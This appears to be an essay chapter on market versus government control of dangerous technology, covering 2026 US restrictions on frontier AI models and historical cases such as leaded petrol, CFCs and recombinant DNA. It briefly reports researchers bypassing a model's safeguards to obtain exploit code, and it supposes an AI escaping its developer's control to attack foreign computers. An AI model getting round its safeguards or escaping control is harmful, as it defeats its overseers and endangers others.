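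Besides permitting or blocking what companies invent, governments create dangerous technologies themselves, including the nuclear and biological arsenals. The American government started the project that produced the first atomic bombs, and the chemical company DuPont built the project's plutonium plant for a fee of one dollar. By the mid-1980s, the world's governments owned about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

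The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after signing a treaty that banned them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. By contrast, 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019 killed a total of nine people, according to a study Leigh cites. He suggests that terrorists lacked the ability rather than the will. Governments have the money, trained staff and secrecy that terrorists lack.

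Governments can ignore externalities even without a profit motive. A government gains security or influence from a weapon, while much of the danger falls on foreigners and future generations. It may also keep the danger secret from voters. A state can therefore have the same reason as a firm to develop too much dangerous capability and too little protection.

This objection weakens any claim that public control is safe in itself, but it does not show that markets are safer. Governments would go on developing weapons even if they left commercial technology unregulated, so the objection applies only to the extra danger of giving a government more control over a technology. For example, officials who inspect a powerful AI model for public safety may also learn how to use it as a weapon. One safeguard is to keep safety inspectors separate from the military, though spy agencies may have much of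 the expertise that inspection requires.

### If one country holds back

A government can bind every developer in its own country but not those abroad. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warns that American limits on releasing and exporting advanced AI could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. When restricting an activity in one country increases it in another, economists call the effect leakage.

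Suppose American and Chinese developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The combined risk is 9.75 percent. If the Americans stop and nothing changes in China, it falls to 5 percent. If Chinese developers take over the Americans' customers and expand until their own risk reaches 10 percent, American restraint has made the world slightly less safe. But if the Chinese developers had been copying American advances, they may slow down too. Leakage therefore depends on how the particular rival responds, and an agreement between the two countries could change that response.

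President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted new curbs. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the main result, a channel for communication about AI safety. In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026), Mills describes a more modest outcome, in which the countries would continue an AI dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. They reached no binding agreement.

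Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Human involvement could mean as little as an officer approving a machine's recommendation after two seconds.

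A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign computers, a quick explanation might keep the country under attack from treating it as an act of war. But the channel would not reveal whether a rival country's laboratories had slowed down, which is what rivals need to know in Fudenberg and Koh's models. The talks set no limit on how far or how fast AI may advance and provided no way to verify one, so they do little to reduce the problem of leakage.

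### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The United States has also tried to control AI at home, which is a recent test of a real government. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model much better at hacking computers than earlier ones. On 2 June President Trump responded to such abilities by signing an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

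The order requires officials to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The test could also miss a model that is useful for making a biological weapon but not good at hacking.

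On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Three days later the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from access, even those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

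Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company says it trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

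If this account is right, the government withdrew a product over an ability that people could easily get elsewhere, which is the kind of mistake we would expect from Hayek's argument. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that the danger was small, and the government has not published its reasons. If Fable 5 was worth $1 billion a day to its users, losing it for 19 days cost them $19 billion. At $10 million a life, that cost would have been justified if the withdrawal had reduced the chance that every American would die by about 1 in 180,000. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government had evidence of any risk remotely like this.

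The order to Anthropic also lacked the main advantage of public control because it did not restrain Anthropic's rivals. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit access to its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

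### A licence without a law?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to compulsory licensing. A company that has seen the government withdraw a rival's product will hesitate to refuse a voluntary request. The think tank is on the political left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is friendlier to the technology industry, also describes the arrangement as involuntary preapproval. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report, says a White House official denied that the government approves releases, but it also found that the administration had begun to decide which companies could have early access.

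The legal basis for the June withdrawal is uncertain because the government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the order probably relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department has regularly used this power to restrict sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but never to bar every foreign national from a product. Another article in Just Security argues that a compulsory licensing system would need authority from a statute, and that the June executive order does not invoke one.

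Some critics suspect that the government had a motive other than safety. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government over limits on the military use of its models, and the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* interprets the withdrawal as part of that feud. The sequence of events does not prove this, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have taken similar action. But because the government made its decision in secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted out of caution or retaliation.

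The rules for future releases are secret too. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models the framework covered. Officials later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

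Stigler's theory fits the large companies' early view of the rules better than the June withdrawal, because a regulator under the industry's control would be unlikely to remove a leading company's newest product. The withdrawal suggests a different weakness, that officials with wide discretion can favour or punish particular companies. Established companies might accept strict rules in exchange for protection from sudden orders.

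### Rules for the regulator

Both problems are reasons to limit what officials can do, but they do not require government to stay out. The Center for American Progress recommends a temporary power to restrict models, along with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to reverse a restriction. Anthropic, which has an interest in predictable rules, wants them set in law and applied equally to all leading developers. The bills before Congress could provide a legal basis.

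Equal rules would restore government's advantage of binding every developer at once, and disclosure would make favouritism easier to detect. Officials could publish their standards and reasons but keep secret the exact method for getting around a safeguard. To understand the danger better, they would also need technical staff and access to the companies' tests.

Court review can be too slow, since a judge may take months to decide a case about an AI model that could do harm within days. A government could instead issue an immediate order that expires after, say, 30 days unless the government persuades a court to extend it. If the order was a mistake, people would lose a month of the technology's benefits. If the danger was real, the government could use that month to collect evidence for the court.

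## What happened when societies restricted a technology, and when they did not?

The American government withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release, but it took half a century to act on the first warnings about leaded petrol. Past cases can show how firms and governments behave when a product may be dangerous. To compare them fairly, we have to ask of each what the developer knew, what it did before anyone forced it to act, who intervened and when, and what good or harm the intervention did.

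### Leaded petrol

In 1921 General Motors was looking for an additive to prevent engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley already knew that alcohol worked. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that he drove from Dayton to Indianapolis that October on petrol with 30 percent alcohol, and told other engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". Two months later his laboratory found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon, costing about a cent, also stopped the knock.

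Alcohol cost more than lead as a petrol additive, and anyone could sell it. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that GM's researchers expected to make more money from lead. In 1923 Midgley calculated that the company could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or $36 million a year. The European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation* concludes that the industry rejected much less harmful additives because no patent protected them.

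GM had plenty of warning. Physicians had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale warned Midgley and his superior about the additive. The chemist Charles Kraus, who had worked with it for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". In 1922 the US Surgeon General asked whether GM had considered public health. Midgley replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration". It had no experimental data, but he was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. GM began sales in February 1923 under the name Ethyl, which left out the word "lead".

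The first people to die from leaded gasoline were the workers who made the additive. In October 1924, five men at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died within a week, after hallucinations and fits of violence. Kovarik counts at least 19 deaths at three plants, while Needleman and Gee put the total at about a dozen. Thomas Midgley, who developed the additive, blamed careless workers and poured the liquid over his hands in front of reporters. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline.

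GM paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust from leaded gasoline on animals. The bureau had to submit its drafts for approval to the Ethyl Corporation, which GM had founded with Standard Oil, and bureau staff wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in their letters. The bureau reported that the danger to the public seemed remote. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, was among the critics who pointed out that good ventilation had kept lead dust from building up in the cages.

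In May 1925 the Surgeon General called both sides of the dispute over leaded petrol to a conference in Washington. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God". The companies said they had no practical alternative, although Midgley's own work had shown otherwise. The Surgeon General had planned to spend days on alternatives, but the meeting ended in less than seven hours.

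The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not, and for the next 40 years GM and the Ethyl Corporation paid for all the studies of the additive. People can learn about a technology's harms by using it, as Gans argues, but only if someone independent looks for them.

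The industry's leading researcher, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and did little harm. He later found it in Mexican farmers and drew the same conclusion. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, so Kehoe had never studied anyone unexposed. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's article and recommended publication so that other scientists could demolish it. The Public Health Service did not renew Patterson's research contract, and the American Petroleum Institute cancelled another.

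The government also helped protect the product. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, which the commission called entirely safe.

Carmakers chose catalytic converters to meet the limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970. Lead ruins the converters, so GM, which had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, now wanted unleaded petrol. In 1973 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a phase-down of lead in petrol. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1976 and held that regulators could act before harm happened.

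Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37 percent. In 1982 the EPA set a limit of 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol, which it cut to 0.10 grams from 1986. Leaded petrol for road vehicles became illegal in the United States in 1996. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, according to the UN Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Algeria, the last of them, stopped selling it in July 2021.

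### What the lead cost

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimate in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 points each. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost an average of 5.9 points. These figures include lead from paint and other sources, but petrol was the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. National surveys of blood lead began only in 1976, so McFarland and colleagues inferred earlier levels from petrol consumption.

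The estimate of 824 million lost IQ points takes the effect of lead on IQ from an analysis that pooled seven studies. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that the pooled analysis might not fully account for children's homes and their parents' intelligence. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that they had chosen their measure of exposure in advance and that several other studies supported it. If family background explains part of the link between lead and IQ, the estimate is too high.

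The European Environment Agency values the damage to children's IQ at €1.50 per gram of lead emitted in towns, based on lost earnings. Petrol contained about a gram of lead per litre until the 1970s, so a US gallon burned in a town did about €5.70 of damage. The 3 cents a gallon that Midgley hoped to earn would be about 60 cents today, roughly a tenth of that damage. The agency puts the yearly damage in EU countries at 4 to 6 percent of GDP.

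The result depends on the discount rate because children exposed to lead lose the earnings decades later. At the agency's rate of 1.4 percent, €100 of earnings lost 40 years from now counts as €57 today. At the 10 percent that American economists used, it counts as about €2. The American analysis still favoured removing the lead and helped persuade the Reagan administration to act. The EPA (2018) estimates that the stricter standards increased net benefits by $6.7 billion.

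Both sides can cite this case, because GM put profit ahead of safety and the government left it to the company to study the danger.

### CFCs

Midgley also led the work at GM that produced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s. CFCs replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, and nobody then had reason to think they would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Their use spread from refrigerators to spray cans, foam and metal cleaning in the electronics industry (Maxwell, 1997).

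In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. They said that losing a tenth of it might cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It also paid for research, and CFC manufacturers bought newspaper advertisements that questioned the theory.

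In a 1986 statement, DuPont explained that it had wanted regulators to wait to restrict CFCs because ozone loss would be gradual and research would provide answers fairly soon. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so those the company sold during the wait would keep destroying ozone long after sales stopped.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers switched to propellants such as butane. Other countries went on using CFCs in spray cans, and total production kept growing, according to Time. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC use by 1999. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, the protocol called for a freeze at 1986 levels, a 20 percent cut by 1994 and another 30 percent by 1999.

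DuPont could have offered a substitute for CFCs earlier. Dialogue Earth reports that the company identified one, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. DuPont then shelved the work because customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were legal. Smith (1998) describes how DuPont led the industry's opposition to further controls, then lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for a binding treaty and even for deeper cuts. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

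A worldwide limit suited DuPont because it bound the company's rivals and created a market for more expensive chemicals. Falkner (2005) argues that firms help to shape environmental treaties because they direct how the technology develops. But a scientific panel had also just reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, so the timing does not show how much self-interest influenced the decision. Either way, the prospect of regulation made it worthwhile to develop the substitute, which then made stricter regulation easier to accept.

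The EPA estimates that the Montreal Protocol and its amendments will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The European Environment Agency says early estimates of the harm from CFCs were too low because CFCs also warm the planet. HFC-134a, a replacement for CFCs, warms it too, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase down HFCs.

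### Scientists who stopped first

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and a colleague feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying kinds of recombinant DNA work, which joins genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

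In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the recombinant DNA research that scientists had voluntarily paused, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules the next year for the research it funded, and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. The delay did little harm. Scientists had used bacteria to make human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982.

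The disaster that Berg's colleague feared never happened, so the pause may not have saved anyone. The pause was still sensible in 1974 by Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, since waiting would do little harm and people expected to learn more. Scientists also used the time to develop weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

Asilomar was incomplete as a collective decision. Most of the participants were scientists who wanted to get back to work, and they left biological weapons off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work proceed with extra safeguards. Almost nobody had money invested in recombinant DNA in 1974, and Berg later warned that a similar agreement would come too late in any field that corporate scientists already dominated.

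In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take either of two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. The scientists said such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and have few natural enemies to stop it from spreading. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves.

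"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", a 2024 paper in *Science*, estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. It recommended that nobody build one, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. It did not oppose work on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs and cannot reproduce. Society would lose little by not building mirror bacteria, because chemists can make many of the useful molecules without a living mirror cell.

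Researchers mostly disagree about where to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, could produce drugs cheaply but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Researchers debated such limits at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. In 2026 restraint still depended largely on voluntary decisions by scientists and funders, which would not bind a laboratory that disagreed.

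### Restrictions that may have cost lives

Holding back a useful technology can kill people, as late drug approvals have. Nuclear power is the most common example outside medicine, because coal plants kill far more people than nuclear plants do, through air pollution. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels.

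Gans attributes the end of new American reactors to safety concerns after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Hansen and Tickner dispute this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. By late 1975, electricity companies had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine, and they ordered only 11 more between 1975 and 1978. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The decline therefore began before the accident, although safety rules and public opposition may have added to the cost of building.

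The closure of working reactors is a better test because the owners had already paid to build them. Germany shut down about half its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power, and that the resulting air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. At that rate, the closures would cause as many deaths in four years as Chernobyl may eventually cause through cancer. The economists first estimated the total cost at $12 billion a year, then at €3 billion to €8 billion in the 2022 version of their paper. Far fewer people would have died if Germany had replaced the reactors with wind and solar power instead of coal.

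Japan also closed its reactors after the accident, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people in 21 large cities then used less heating, which caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014. They concluded that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident.

The best-known claim about genetically modified (GM) crops is that the delay in growing Golden Rice has harmed children. Its inventors added genes that make the grain produce a source of vitamin A, because a lack of the vitamin blinds and kills young children. They announced it in 2000 and, with the seed company Syngenta, offered free licences to poor farmers. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting, but a court blocked it in 2024. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million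 years of life over a decade because of the delay.

That estimate assumes that farmers could have grown the rice soon after 2000. The first version contained little of the vitamin source, and a version with much more appeared only in 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the main obstacle was plant breeding, because the rice still yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. Regulation probably slowed the work, but nobody can say by how many years.

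The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than other foods. Based on current evidence, Europeans gained little safety from the halt, but rich shoppers with plenty of other food also lost much less than a child who lacks vitamin A.

### Late lessons and false alarms

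The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains fourteen case studies, including ones on asbestos, radiation and CFCs. A second volume in 2013 added leaded petrol. In every case in the first volume, people had early warnings of a danger but failed to prevent the harm.

In the second volume, *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* (Le Menestrel and Rode) looks for patterns in how companies behaved. In virtually every case, the company expected to profit from carrying on. Scientific uncertainty gave it a reason to demand more research, and its funding influenced which studies researchers carried out. By sponsoring the studies most likely to favour it, a company can get the results it wants without falsifying them. Managers also find it hard to accept that their work harms people.

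Some industries called for caution, usually because another industry's product was harming them. French oyster farmers supported limits on a toxic boat paint, and beekeepers fought an insecticide. Needleman and Gee describe a rarer case from the 1830s, in which the head of the Wedgwood pottery asked the British government to regulate his own industry. He wanted to protect his workers from lead without losing business to less scrupulous competitors. Other manufacturers resisted, and industry-wide regulation took about 30 years to arrive.

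A collection of missed warnings cannot show how often warnings are wrong. The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap in its first volume. It had invited industry representatives to send examples of needless precaution but found none suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation.

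A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met this standard. In about a third of the cases, the risk was real, and in another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. In most of the others, regulators had never acted, or critics had considered only one of several risks.

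The four mistakes were the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on food irradiation, and a government decision to plant extra maize because of a crop disease. Only the saccharin and irradiation measures restricted a product. The most serious mistake was the vaccination campaign, which reached 40 million people and led to some deaths, although the expected epidemic did not occur.

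Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count shows that critics of regulation often choose bad examples, but the 88 cases are not a random sample of precautions, so it doesn't follow that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken. Their definition of a false alarm also excludes a rule that costs far too much to reduce a small but real risk, which is the mistake economists worry about most. It also excludes the American halt in reactor building, since no law required it.

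### What the record leaves out

The four technologies in the table differ greatly in how long people took to respond to a warning.

| Technology | First clear warning | First lasting restraint | Money at stake | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1973 | Large and growing | Alcohol, which anyone could sell |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 | A small part of DuPont's sales | HFCs, which DuPont could patent |
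| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | 1974 | Almost none yet | Weakened bacteria |
| Mirror bacteria | 2024 | 2024 | None yet | Mirror molecules made by chemists |

Restraint came fastest where developers had little to lose, though four cases cannot prove a rule, and the evidence was stronger for some than for others. But the history of leaded petrol does show that a substitute makes little difference if the companies that control the market would profit less from it.

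People also survived every one of these mistakes, in one case partly by luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have developed chemicals like CFCs with bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently. He thought the world would then have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before scientists understood the cause. Leaded petrol did terrible damage over fifty years, but people were still able to discover the mistake and stop using it.

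Successful prevention is hard to identify in the historical record. Suppose regulators block ten new technologies, one of which would have caused a disaster. None of the ten will have any victims, so unless scientists keep studying them, nobody will know which one was dangerous, and critics may list them all as false alarms.

None of these cases involves a technology that promised enormous profits, had no good substitute and met with firm restraint before it did any harm. Nuclear weapons promised power instead of profit, and governments built tens of thousands of them. We would expect to find no such case if restraint fails whenever the gains are large enough, as Barnett and colleagues argue, but also if people had rarely tried to restrain such technologies.
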